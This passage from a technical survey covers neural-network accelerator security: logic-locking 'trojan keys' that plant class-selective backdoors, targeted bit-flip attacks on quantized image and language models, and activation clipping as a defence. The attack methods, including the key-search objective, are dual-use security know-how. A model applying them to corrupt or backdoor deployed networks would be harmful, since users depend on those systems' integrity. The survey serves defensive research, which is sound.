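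*CAS-Lock* claims to avoid the dilemma by adding a cascade of key-controlled AND and OR gates. Its designers say the cascade resists the SAT attack while still causing a substantial number of errors. They acknowledge that this contradicts other research, which found the trade-off unavoidable.

Locks that cause few errors under a wrong key are also a poor defence against trojans. A foundry could pick a 32-bit key at random and simulate the circuit with it. If the lock works like SARLock, the simulation would be wrong for about one input in 4.3 billion. The foundry could then find rare signals and test payloads almost as well as if it had the right key.

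SARLock resembles a trojan because, with a wrong key, it flips an output only when one rare input arrives. *TroLL* (2023) identifies such similarities between locks and trojans and uses locking structures to build trojans that are hard to detect.

### A backdoor made from a wrong key

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no extra circuit. In the paper's scenario, a foundry makes more accelerators than the owner ordered and looks for a wrong key that makes the accelerator misclassify one kind of object while leaving most other answers correct. The foundry activates the surplus chips with this "trojan key" and sells them outside the owner's official channels.

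The circuit is exactly what the owner designed, so the result is not a hardware trojan. Comparing the chip with its layout would reveal nothing, and the model file is also unchanged.

The lock in their tests acts on the output of a neuron's activation function f:

a = g(f(w·x + b); k)

With the right key k, the locking function g leaves the value unchanged. With a wrong key, it causes a large error in values within a narrow range that depends on the key. The example neuron from earlier sections outputs 2.3 for one input and 1.5 for another. If a wrong key sets that range to 2.2 to 2.4, the 1.5 stays correct, but the 2.3 becomes much larger or smaller. If pictures of cars usually produce about 2.3 and other pictures do not, the network's mistakes will mostly be on cars.

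Searching every key would take too long, so the attacker trains the key as if it were a weight. All the real weights stay fixed. The aim is to find

trojan key = arg min<sub>k</sub> L(U, Y; k)

where

L = −Σ<sub>c</sub> Y<sub>c</sub> log softmax(F(U, k))<sub>c</sub>

U stands for the input images and Y for the answers the attacker wants, which are wrong for the chosen class. F(U, k) gives the network's logits under key k, and softmax converts them to probabilities. L is small when the network assigns high probability to the attacker's answers.

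The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip with an open scan chain. They don't need the weights, because the scan chain exposes each neuron's inputs and outputs. Under the threat model, the attacker also has no training data, though training the key still requires some example images.

Xu and colleagues simulated the attack on an MLP that classified MNIST digits and on ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs. In each accelerator they locked one hardware neuron, which computed one randomly chosen neuron of the network. They attacked class 1 and then class 6, which are cars and frogs in CIFAR-10. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the averages calculated from the paper's figures for each class.

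| Network | Attacked class | Change for that class | Average change for the other nine | Worst change among the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 |
| MLP | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 |

The attack worked best on ResNeXt29, the largest network, where accuracy on the attacked class fell by an average of 74 points. It was less selective on the MLP. Attacking the digit 1 also lowered accuracy on the digit 9 by 22 points, while attacking the digit 6 raised accuracy on 9s by 14.3 points. The unlocked MLP must therefore have misclassified at least one 9 in seven, a poor result for such an easy task.

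On ResNet18, the trojan key made the network misclassify 52.7% of cars and 68% of frogs. Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. When the researchers tried to make the network classify each class as class 0 (aeroplanes) or class 9 (lorries), the share of images classified as the target rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average. The attack worked best on cars, 14.5% of which were classified as lorries. The attacker can control when the error occurs but not how large it is, so they cannot steer the network towards a particular answer.

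An accelerator normally uses the same hardware for many neurons. When Xu and colleagues assigned two of the MLP's neurons to the locked hardware, the attack did more damage to the other classes. Assigning up to five of ResNeXt29's neurons made no difference to the attack. In a real accelerator, one processing element may compute thousands of neurons, and they suggest this could make a trojan key harder to find but also more powerful.

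The backdoor is easier to notice than most of the trojans described earlier. Its trigger is a whole class of ordinary images rather than a rare sticker, so a standard accuracy test would set it off. ResNeXt29's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 8 to 9 points, which a buyer who knew the model's normal accuracy should notice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future attack could target a feature found in only a few images.

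The results also depend on how wide a range of values the lock corrupts. Xu and colleagues simulated errors across a small group of nearby values. A lock that corrupted only one exact 32-bit value would rarely change a neuron's output, so a trojan key would have little effect.

### Who can load the wrong key

In the attack Xu and colleagues describe, the foundry can load the wrong key into surplus chips because it keeps them and activates them itself. Chips that go back to the owner get the right key, so the basic attack threatens people who buy from unofficial sellers. To compromise a genuine chip, an attacker would have to replace its key later.

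Reimann and colleagues showed how this might happen on the MiG-V, a processor that stores its key in flash memory and copies it to internal registers when it starts. On the evaluation board, anyone with access to the debugging port can rewrite the stored key. A finished product would restrict that access, so the researchers also built a trojan and tested it in a copy of the processor on an FPGA. The trojan holds up to 1,024 alternative keys, and an attacker's software can switch between them and the right key while the processor runs. Adding it increased the number of lookup tables by 0.47% and flip-flops, which store single bits, by 0.21%.

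A root of trust that accepted only keys signed by the owner would stop malicious firmware from loading a wrong key. It should also make surplus chips harder to sell, since they would have no certificate from the owner and would fail attestation. But a foundry could alter the root of trust in the chips it makes for itself, for instance by replacing the public key used to check signatures, and a buyer who didn't ask for attestation would not find out.

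In a genuine chip, a trojan like the one in the MiG-V could sit between the key register and the key gates. The root of trust would check the right key and report it correctly, while the gates received a different one. Storing the key in fuses would not help, because the trojan would leave the stored key unchanged. None of these studies tested a root of trust against a trojan key.

### Choosing a safer lock

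Xu and colleagues' attack relies on wrong keys that do little damage, so a lock whose every wrong key ruined the whole computation would prevent a selective backdoor. CAS-Lock causes more errors than SARLock, but Xu and colleagues still count it among the schemes their simulated lock represents. Randomly placed XOR gates can also cause many errors, but they are the kind of lock that the SAT attack breaks most easily.

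The MiG-V processor is locked with XOR and XNOR gates. Reimann and colleagues flipped each of its 1,024 key bits in turn. Many flips stopped the processor from starting or communicating, while others had no noticeable effect on the four cryptographic programs tested. Two flips exposed the ChaCha cipher's encryption key, one of them completely.

The complete leak came from a key gate that swapped two instructions, OR and AND. ChaCha repeatedly rotates numbers by shifting one copy to the left and another to the right, then joining the pieces with OR. The pieces don't overlap, so joining them with AND gives only zeros. With much of the scrambling gone, the encryption key was easy to read from the output when the program encrypted a message of all zeros. The processor still booted normally, so a chosen wrong locking key can do precise damage even when many other wrong keys stop the chip altogether.

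In a 2025 study, Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues automatically searched for such leaks in five cryptographic circuits that had none before locking. When the circuits were locked with randomly placed XOR and XNOR gates, an attacker who changed only the locking key could expose up to 73.83% of the encryption key. With a lock made of multiplexers, the attacker could expose up to 25%. ASSURE, which hides constants, operations and branches in the design, was relatively secure against this attacker, but could leak the whole encryption key to an attacker who also controlled the circuit's other inputs. These figures measure how much of an encryption key leaks, so they do not show which lock would best resist a trojan key in an accelerator.

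Some of the worst leaks in the 2025 study came from key gates in control circuits, which let an attacker release data before the chip had finished encrypting it. Locking the control circuits may therefore not be safer than locking the arithmetic, even if a wrong key is more likely to stop the chip altogether.

Recent locks for accelerators have not settled the question. Li and colleagues tested LLA, the language-model lock described in the previous section, with 100 random wrong keys, and all of them made a model perform badly. Without the mixing step, the model still worked fairly well with some wrong keys. The mixing step therefore seems to remove the wrong keys that do little damage, and a trojan key would have to be one of these. But a random sample could easily miss a key that an attacker had searched for. The researchers did not test chosen keys, and they assume that an attacker cannot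 run an unauthorised model on the chip.

*REDACTOR* (2025) applies a different method, eFPGA redaction, to neural network accelerators. The owner replaces part of the circuit with a small programmable block and loads the missing function after manufacture. The foundry learns less than it would from a circuit with key gates, because the layout doesn't contain that function. But whoever controls the loading can put a different function in the block, which may give an attacker more freedom than choosing a wrong key would.

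Both studies of leaks recommend checking a circuit after locking it and locking it again if the check finds a problem. An accelerator's owner could similarly run Xu and colleagues' key search on the locked design before sending it to the foundry. This would be most useful for a chip built for one known network. For a general-purpose accelerator, the owner would have to guess which networks customers will run, and a key that is harmless for one network might create a backdoor in another.

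## How low-precision numbers limit a corrupted value

The format of a chip's numbers limits an attacker because it determines how far one flipped bit can move a value. Unlike locks and roots of trust, it doesn't depend on a secret key. Chip designers adopted low-precision formats to save memory and speed up arithmetic, so any protection is a side effect. This protection works well against a single random error, but much less well against someone who can choose what to change.

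### One flipped bit in two formats

The eight exponent bits of a 32-bit floating-point number set its rough size. If they spell the whole number e, the exact size is

|w| = m × 2<sup>e − 127</sup>

where m lies between 1 and 2 and comes from the mantissa, the bits for the remaining digits. For 0.5, m is 1 and e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254. The value is then 2<sup>127</sup>, about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

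An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number q between −128 and 127. Many weights share one scale s, and the weight is

w = s × q

The usual encoding is two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.5 has q = 64, or 01000000. Flipping the top bit gives 11000000, which is −128 + 64 = −64, so the weight becomes −0.5.

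The top bit is worth more than any other, so one flip can never change a weight by more than

|Δw| ≤ 128 × s

An attacker who rewrites all eight bits can move the weight across the whole range, a change of at most 255 × s. Designers often choose s so that the largest weight in a layer has q = 127. One flip then changes a weight by at most slightly more than the size of that largest weight. A layer with one unusually large weight needs a larger s, so a flip can change its other weights by more. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) notes that the same flipped bit can therefore cause different changes in different models.

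Newer chips also use floating-point formats with only 8 or 4 bits. The numbers in their names are the counts of exponent and mantissa bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. The table gives each format's largest value before any scaling.

| Format | Largest value | 0.5 after the top exponent bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
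| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| float16 (16 bits, 5 of them exponent) | 65,504 | 32,768 |
| E5M2 (8 bits) | 57,344 | 32,768 |
| E4M3 (8 bits) | 448 | 128 |
| E2M1 (4 bits) | 6 | 3 |

The number of exponent bits matters more than the total number of bits. Bfloat16 is half as long as a 32-bit number but gives no extra protection, and E5M2 is hardly safer than float16. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that a 4-bit E2M1 number can only have a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6.

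### How much damage a single flip does

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019), the founding study of single-bit damage, flipped bits one at a time in the parameters of 19 image classifiers. It classed a parameter as vulnerable if at least one of these flips removed more than 10% of the network's original accuracy.

The study tested each bit of every parameter in eight small networks trained on MNIST digits. Doing the same for the VGG16 network on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for its five ImageNet networks the study flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

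In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every network had at least one parameter where a single bit flip removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy.

Flipping the top exponent bit caused most of the damage, and only when the bit changed from 0 to 1. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so this bit is normally 0, while the next few exponent bits are usually already 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight, which seldom matters much.

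Positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones, because a huge negative weight usually makes a neuron's sum negative, and ReLU turns that into zero. The one network outside the usual range used PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable.

Hong and colleagues then tested two remedies. They stored the weights of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, in fewer bits. In other networks they capped activations, either at 6, using ReLU6, or at the largest value they had seen in each layer during normal use.

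| Network | Remedy | Accuracy before and after | Vulnerable parameters before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 8-bit integer weights | 99.2%, 99.0% | 49.0%, 0% |
| LeNet-5 | Weights of −1 or 1 | 99.2%, 98.4% | 49.0%, 1.0% |
| AlexNet | ReLU6, no retraining | 56.5%, 39.8% | 47.3%, 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Limit for each layer | 56.5%, 56.5% | 47.3%, 5.3% |
| VGG16 | Limit for each layer | 64.3%, 64.3% | 41.1%, 12.1% |

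With 8-bit weights, no single bit flip reduced LeNet-5's accuracy by more than a tenth. This result comes from one small network and covers only one flip at a time. Limiting activations helped larger networks too, though a low limit also reduced their accuracy when no values were corrupted. ReLU6 did not protect the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace.

### From memory faults to trojans

Hong and colleagues studied memory faults, particularly Rowhammer, and did not test a hardware trojan, but the bound applies to a trojan too because it depends only on the number format. The small trojan in the first section uses an exclusive-or gate to flip the bit on one wire. It would change a weight of 0.5 to 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> if the wire carried the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, but only to −0.5 if the wire carried the top bit of the 8-bit integer in the example.

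The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and tried four of those flips on five ImageNet networks with float16 weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either one could reduce ResNet-50's accuracy from about 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit the mantissa and had almost no effect.

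Error correction would have repaired these single flips, but the researchers had it turned off. They did not attack 8-bit weights. Both damaging flips were in the second-highest bit of a byte, so in an 8-bit integer either one would have changed the weight by only 64 times its quantization scale.

Faults in the arithmetic itself are closer to what many trojans do, and they follow a similar pattern. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports tests that flipped bits during a language model's calculations instead of in its stored weights. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top exponent bit of a float16 number reduced one model's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in other positions left it between 80.5% and 92.9%. Bfloat16 was more fragile because it has more exponent bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) covers faults in individual GPU instructions. There, too,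 the highest two of 32 bits were the most sensitive, and flips in the lowest 13 were almost harmless.

A trojan is less constrained than Rowhammer, which depends on finding weak memory cells in useful places. Whenever its trigger fires, the trojan can change several bits in each of many values. Low precision still bounds each value, but it doesn't limit how many values the trojan changes.

### A few well-chosen changes

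A bounded change can still alter a neuron's output. Suppose the example neuron stores its weights 0.5, −1 and 2 as 8-bit integers with a scale of 1/32. The weight 0.5 is then stored as q = 16, and flipping its top bit gives −112, which represents −3.5. With inputs 2, 1 and 1, the neuron's sum falls from 1.5 to −6.5, and ReLU outputs zero. The weight changed by 4, the most a single bit flip can change it, and the input of 2 doubled the effect on the sum.

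Most neurons matter too little for one such error to ruin a network, so an attacker has to find the few that do. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, developed a search for them. The attacker runs a batch of images through the network and calculates how strongly each stored bit affects the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

∂L / ∂b

In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the largest effect, records the new loss and flips the bit back. After trying every layer, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most, then repeats the search on the damaged network to find the next bit.

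Low precision made random bit flips much less likely to break a ResNet-18. In the floating-point version, one flip in the top exponent bit of a random weight was enough to break the network, while 100 random flips in the 8-bit version reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker who knew the weights could still reduce the 8-bit version's accuracy from nearly 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, by flipping 13 of its roughly 93 million bits.

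Using fewer bits did not clearly make networks harder to attack. Rakin and colleagues compared 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions of four networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and found no obvious relation between the number of bits and the number of flips an attack needed. Attackers mostly flip the top bit, which changes the value the most. *DeepNcode* (2024) reports that 80.4% of the flips in thousands of simulated attacks on 8-bit networks hit that bit.

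Later attacks need less information. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) looked for large weights in the first layers and reversed their signs. This leaves each weight's magnitude unchanged, so no limit on magnitude would catch it. The simplest version of the attack requires only the stored weights. A second version also runs one random input through the network, and with it a single sign flip removed 99.4% of the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50.

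Random sign flips are mostly harmless in image networks, where Galil and colleagues found that many models tolerated up to 100,000 of them. Hong and colleagues concluded that sign flips could not do severe damage because a flip changes a typical weight by at most 2, but on their ImageNet networks they tested only the top exponent bit.

Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan that worked on an accelerator with 8-bit weights, which is direct evidence that low precision does not stop a targeted attack. They also designed a backdoor for a face-recognition network in software, but did not run it on the chip. It changed only five weights, and there were still only five differences after conversion to 8 bits.

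### Binarised weights

If eight-bit weights still allow too much damage, a designer can use one-bit weights. Each weight is then −1 or 1, usually multiplied by a shared scale, so an error can only flip its sign, which changes the value by at most twice the scale. *RA-BNN* (2021) describes binarised weights as the most effective defence tried until then against Rakin and colleagues' attack.

Low-precision numbers are less effective against an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. *T-BFA* (2020) reports that a targeted version of the bit search still succeeded more than 97% of the time on a binarised network. It needed about five times as many flips as before binarisation, but still no more than tens. Galil and colleagues also list binarisation among the defences that their sign flips get around.

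*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports a more favourable result, in which 65 Rowhammer bit flips were not enough to insert a backdoor into a binarised network. The method could make no more flips than the number of memory pages the model filled, and a binarised model fills very few. The researchers warn that faults without this restriction might still work. A trojan between the memory and the processing elements would not have this limit, although its designer would still have to find room for the extra circuitry.

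Binarised networks also tend to keep some layers in higher precision. In Hong and colleagues' version of LeNet-5, the first layer was not binarised and contained 150 of the 623 parameters that remained vulnerable. Another 420 were in the last layer.

### Large activations in language models

Language models have a weakness that a bound on weights does not cover. If an activation x multiplies a weight that is wrong by Δw, the error in the result is

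Δy = x × Δw

A few activations in these models are far larger than the rest. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found one in OPT-125M, a small language model, that reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight multiplied by this activation therefore did at least 30 times as much damage as the same error in a weight multiplied by a typical neighbour.

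This helps explain why even random flips can break an 8-bit language model. In each of 500 trials, Liu and Chen flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, and the model failed badly in 26 of them. In representative failures, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone. All of those they traced were in weights attached to the same large activation.

Their remedy mixes the activations so that no single one is so large, and mixes the weights in a matching way to keep the result almost the same. In 1,000 random trials on each model tested, none failed. The extra work slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% on an NVIDIA H200. The tests covered only flips in stored 8-bit weights, so they don't show whether the remedy works against a trojan that alters the mixed activations or the final scores.

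Deliberate attacks need few bit flips even in very large models. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports that 50 flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit model with 32 billion parameters to below 10% on several tests, while its text remained fairly natural. *SBFA* (2025) describes single-flip attacks that brought both bfloat16 and 8-bit models close to zero accuracy, though some attacks on the 8-bit models could also target values left in floating point. Still, *TFL* (2026) notes that attacks on 8-bit models typically require more flips than attacks on higher-precision ones.

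### Scale factors, accumulators and logits

An "8-bit" network usually contains many numbers with more than eight bits. The scale, for example, is often a 32-bit floating-point number. In the first example, the weight 0.5 was stored as q = 64 with a scale of 1/128. Flipping the top exponent bit of the scale turns 1/128 into 2<sup>121</sup>, so the weight becomes 64 × 2<sup>121</sup> = 2<sup>127</sup>, or 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Flipping the same bit in a weight of 0.5 stored directly in 32-bit floating point gives the same result, but flipping it in the scale multiplies every weight that shares the scale by the same factor.

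Four-bit formats have the same weakness. In MXFP4, which current NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs support directly, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale of eight exponent bits. Flipping the lowest of these bits doubles or halves every number in the block. Flipping the highest from 0 to 1 normally multiplies them by 2<sup>128</sup>. NVFP4, NVIDIA's alternative, uses an E4M3 scale for every 16 numbers, but adds a 32-bit scale for the whole set of weights.

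*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compares random bit flips in high-precision values with flips in the quantized weights of four image networks and four language models. In almost all cases, flips in the high-precision values disturbed a larger share of the activations and did more damage. An attacker who targets these values may not need to search for which bits to flip.

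Some compressed formats spread an error to many weights, even when no value becomes extreme. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counts how many weights change after one stored bit flips in a layer of Llama-3-8B. The flip changed one weight in the uncompressed model and 70 with AWQ, a common quantization method. With Seed-Q, which regenerates weights from stored seeds, it could change 16.77 million weights, or 99.99% of the layer. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, many of which may be small.

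The running total in a processing element also needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can give a 16-bit result, and adding thousands of these results takes even more bits, so accelerators commonly use a 32-bit accumulator. If weights and activations both have a scale of 1/128, a sum of 1.5 is stored as 24,576. A trojan that flips the accumulator's second-highest bit adds 2<sup>30</sup>, and the sum becomes 65,537.5. With the same scales, flipping one bit in a weight could change the sum by at most 1.

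In hidden layers, the chip next converts the sum back to an 8-bit activation, which often limits the damage. Any value above the 8-bit range becomes the largest one allowed, so the next layer receives a wrong value but not an enormous one. The conversion doesn't help if the trojan changes the activation afterwards, but the new value must still fit in 8 bits.

The final logits may never go through that conversion. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that the result of an MXFP4 multiplication is not in MXFP4, and a chip has to convert it only if another MXFP4 operation will use it. No layer follows the logits, so a designer can leave them in a wider format. HAMLOCK's payload, which raises the exponent of one logit, could then work on a chip whose other layers use low precision.

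Storing the logits in eight bits would prevent enormous scores, but it would not stop a trojan like *FINN-Tro* from swapping two ordinary ones.

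## Clipping activations to a fixed range

A corrupted value can be as large as the number format allows, which may be far above anything the network normally computes. Activation clipping sets a tighter limit chosen for the particular network. Engineers developed it to protect against random hardware faults, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from such faults. A trojan's designer, however, can choose where an error occurs and how large it is.

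### One corrupted activation

The usual clipping rule adds a ceiling T to ReLU:

a = min(max(z, 0), T)

Negative pre-activations become 0, values between 0 and T pass unchanged, and anything larger becomes T. ReLU6 is the case T = 6. Networks for small devices often use it, because a fixed range suits short number formats. Another rule treats any value above T as an error and replaces it with zero:

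a = z if 0 ≤ z ≤ T, otherwise a = 0

Suppose a neuron should output 2, but a trojan raises its value to 1,000 before clipping. The neuron feeds into the logit of a rival class with a weight of 0.3. Without a ceiling, the trojan raises that logit by 0.3 × (1,000 − 2) = 299.4. A ceiling of 6 limits the increase to 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2.

| Rule | Value passed on | Change in the rival's logit | If the correct class led by 5 | If it led by 1 |
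|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1,000 | +299.4 | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Clip to 6 | 6 | +1.2 | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| Zero above 6 | 0 | −0.6 | Correct answer | Correct answer |

Zeroing works best here only because the neuron raises the wrong class's score. If it raised the correct class's score with a weight of 0.6, zeroing it would lower that score by 1.2, enough to overturn a lead of 1.

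The example also assumes that clipping happens after the trojan changes the activation. If the trojan instead changes it between the clipping circuit and the buffer, the next layer reads 1,000.

### Choosing the ceiling

The ceiling must be low enough to block large errors but high enough to keep the values the network needs. In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) search for the best ceiling for each layer. They run clean images through the network and record the layer's largest activation. They then simulate random faults in the weights and measure accuracy with different ceilings, using the zeroing rule. Lowering the ceiling from the recorded maximum makes the network more tolerant of faults until, below a certain point, accuracy collapses.

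The best ceiling was always below the largest clean activation. To find this ceiling, a program divides the range into three parts, tests the four boundary values and repeats the process around the best one. The method needs only a small set of validation images and leaves the weights unchanged.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a more conservative method called Ranger. Ranger sets each ceiling at the largest activation seen in a random 20% of the training data, and it lowers values above the ceiling to the ceiling instead of to zero. On new images, values in the VGG16 network exceeded their ceilings in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Ranger did not reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks tested.

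Ranger also applies a layer's ceiling to the steps that follow, such as pooling, which combines neighbouring activations into one. In one of the paper's examples, a fault during pooling changes a 2 into 1,026. If the next ceiling is 1,000, clipping there barely reduces the error, but applying the earlier layer's ceiling of 10 to the pooling output reduces the value to 10.

The same researchers measured how much accuracy a network that predicts a car's steering angle loses when the ceilings are lowered. The table gives the errors in degrees, measured without faults.

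| Share of sampled activations at or below the ceiling | Average steering error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65 | 6.07 |
| 99.9% | 2.88 | 8.57 |
| 99% | 4.08 | 12.37 |
| 98% | 4.88 | 13.94 |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99.9% cut the share of faults that turned the steering by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. It also raised the average error by 9% and the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, by 41%. The paper calls this loss of accuracy marginal, but large mistakes matter most in a car.

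A fixed ceiling such as 6 can reduce accuracy even more if the network was not trained with it, as Hong and colleagues found with AlexNet.

Neurons in the same layer can have very different normal ranges, so a single ceiling is too high for some and too low for others. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, give every neuron its own. Each ceiling starts at the neuron's largest activation on the training data. A short extra round of training then lowers the ceilings while the weights stay fixed, by minimising

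L = L₀ + (ζ/N) Σ λᵢ²

L₀ is again the ordinary training loss, λᵢ is the ceiling of neuron i, and N is the number of neurons. The constant ζ sets how strongly training pushes the ceilings down. For ResNet50, this training took about 21 minutes, compared with 340 minutes for the original training.

### Results against random faults

Researchers test these designs by flipping random bits. Some flip bits in the stored weights at a given rate. At a rate of one in a million, a network with ten million 32-bit weights would have about 320 wrong bits. Other researchers flip one bit during the computation each time the network runs.

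Later designs extend clipping to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Global Clipper* (Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) protects transformers that detect objects in pictures, and *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects language models.

| Design | Random faults | Without and with protection | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-ClipAct | 5 in 10 million weight bits | AlexNet accuracy: 51.2%, 69.4% (72.8% without faults) | Not reported |
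| Ranger | One bit per run | Wrong answers from six image classifiers: 14.92%, 0.44% | 0.53% more arithmetic |
| FitAct | 3 in a million parameter bits | VGG16 accuracy: about 10%, 90.3% (93.6% without faults) | 5.2% more time, 2.9% more memory |
| Global Clipper | One bit per run | Faulty object detections: about 6%, nearly 0% | Described as minimal |
| FT2 | One or two bits per run | 92.92% fewer wrong answers from seven language models | 3.42% more time |

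Clipping helps more in unlucky cases than averages suggest. Hoang and colleagues ran each AlexNet test 50 times. With 5 flipped bits per 100 million, the unprotected network's lowest accuracy was 13.66%, while the protected network's lowest accuracy stayed close to normal.

Some of the tested fault rates are far higher than those in most chips. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of one in 10 billion to one in 100 million bits for on-chip memory at normal voltage. Rates of one in a million or more are typical of systems exposed to radiation. These rates are of little use for assessing trojans, because an attacker decides how many values to corrupt.

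Researchers disagree about whether to set activations above the ceiling to the ceiling value or to zero. Ghavami and colleagues found that Ranger, which uses the ceiling value, gave almost no protection once more than one bit in 10 million was wrong, because corrupted activations still reached the next layer at that value. In the earlier Ranger study, zeroing these activations in VGG16 spoiled the answers for three of five images, a very small sample. The two teams also simulated different faults, either of which a trojan could cause. Ranger's main tests introduced one wrong value per run, whereas Ghavami and colleagues corrupted many stored parameters at once, so many activations could reach their ceilings together.

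The comparison with FT-ClipAct is also uncertain. Ghavami and colleagues measured its accuracy on VGG16 at 61.6% with 3 wrong bits per million, but its designers reported large gains on their version of VGG-16 at more than three times that error rate. Different networks and number formats may explain part of the gap.

### Transformers and language models

Limiting values only at the activation functions leaves much of a transformer unprotected. Its attention layers, which calculate how relevant each part of the input is to every other part, rely on large linear layers with no ReLU after them. They also contain a softmax step, and clipping it in the same way would harm the network. Sved and colleagues therefore added upper and lower limits to the linear layers inside attention. On one network, DINO-DETR, this nearly eliminated faulty detections caused by errors in neurons and kept those caused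 by errors in weights below about 3%.

Zeroing out-of-range values worked at the activation functions of Lite-DETR, a related network, but clipping them to the limit worked better in its attention layers. Combining the two rules reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for errors in neurons.

Language models are harder to protect because they normally produce a few very large values. FT2 therefore sets out-of-range values to the limit rather than to zero, which would erase values the model needs. Finding suitable limits in advance is also slow, taking between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, depending on the model and task, according to the FT2 paper.

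The training data may also be unavailable, and limits measured on other data can reduce accuracy. In a small test with no faults, such limits reduced it by 1.09% to 1.81%. An unprotected model typically went wrong in 0.92% to 3.03% of runs with one random flipped bit. Those errors arise only in the few real runs that contain a flipped bit, whereas badly chosen limits affect every run.

FT2 records the range of values in the most critical layers while the model produces the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer, then uses that range to set limits for the remaining tokens. This avoids the need to measure ranges in advance. On one set of mathematics problems, with flips only in exponent bits, Llama2-7B still gave wrong answers in 0.19% of runs with FT2 and 1.25% with Global Clipper.

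The method depends on the first token being computed correctly. *FT2* reports that random faults at that stage had little effect, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* found the stage particularly vulnerable. That study proposes generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which caught 82.20% of faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. A trojan that fired during the first token could also raise the limits meant to contain it later, though these studies did not test this. Generating the token twice would not expose a trojan that made the same error both times.

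Other recent designs combine range limits with error correction. *FT-Transformer* (2025) uses checksums for the matrix arithmetic in attention and restricts selected neuron values. *RangeGuard* (2026) applies limits to error correction and is designed to keep the remaining error small, even when it does not restore the exact value.

### An attacker who knows the ceiling

All these designs were tested against random faults, not against an adversary who knows the clipping limit and plans around it. Ranger's fault model also excludes errors in the processor's control logic, where a trojan could be placed. The discussion below of such an adversary therefore rests mostly on reasoning, not experiments.

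In the opening example, one neuron pushed to the ceiling of 6 raises the rival's logit by 1.2. Five similar neurons would raise it by 6, enough to overturn a lead of 5, with every activation still in the permitted range. Clipping would force the attacker to alter more neurons, which makes the trojan larger and perhaps easier to find. In Clements and Lao's tests with tanh, bounded activations likewise made the trojan bigger but rarely stopped it.

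A wider normal range lets a trojan change activations more without being clipped. In the small language model that Liu and Chen studied, a shared ceiling high enough for the one very large activation would let a trojan raise a neighbouring activation from 0.2 to 6, a thirtyfold increase. Separate ceilings, like those in FitAct, should restrict such changes more tightly, but they require storing many more limits. Those limits would be another target, since a trojan could weaken the protection by raising a stored ceiling, without altering any activation.

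No ceiling stops a trojan that makes activations smaller. Zhao and colleagues' memory trojan writes zeros, which both clipping rules accept.

### When the clipping circuit has the trojan

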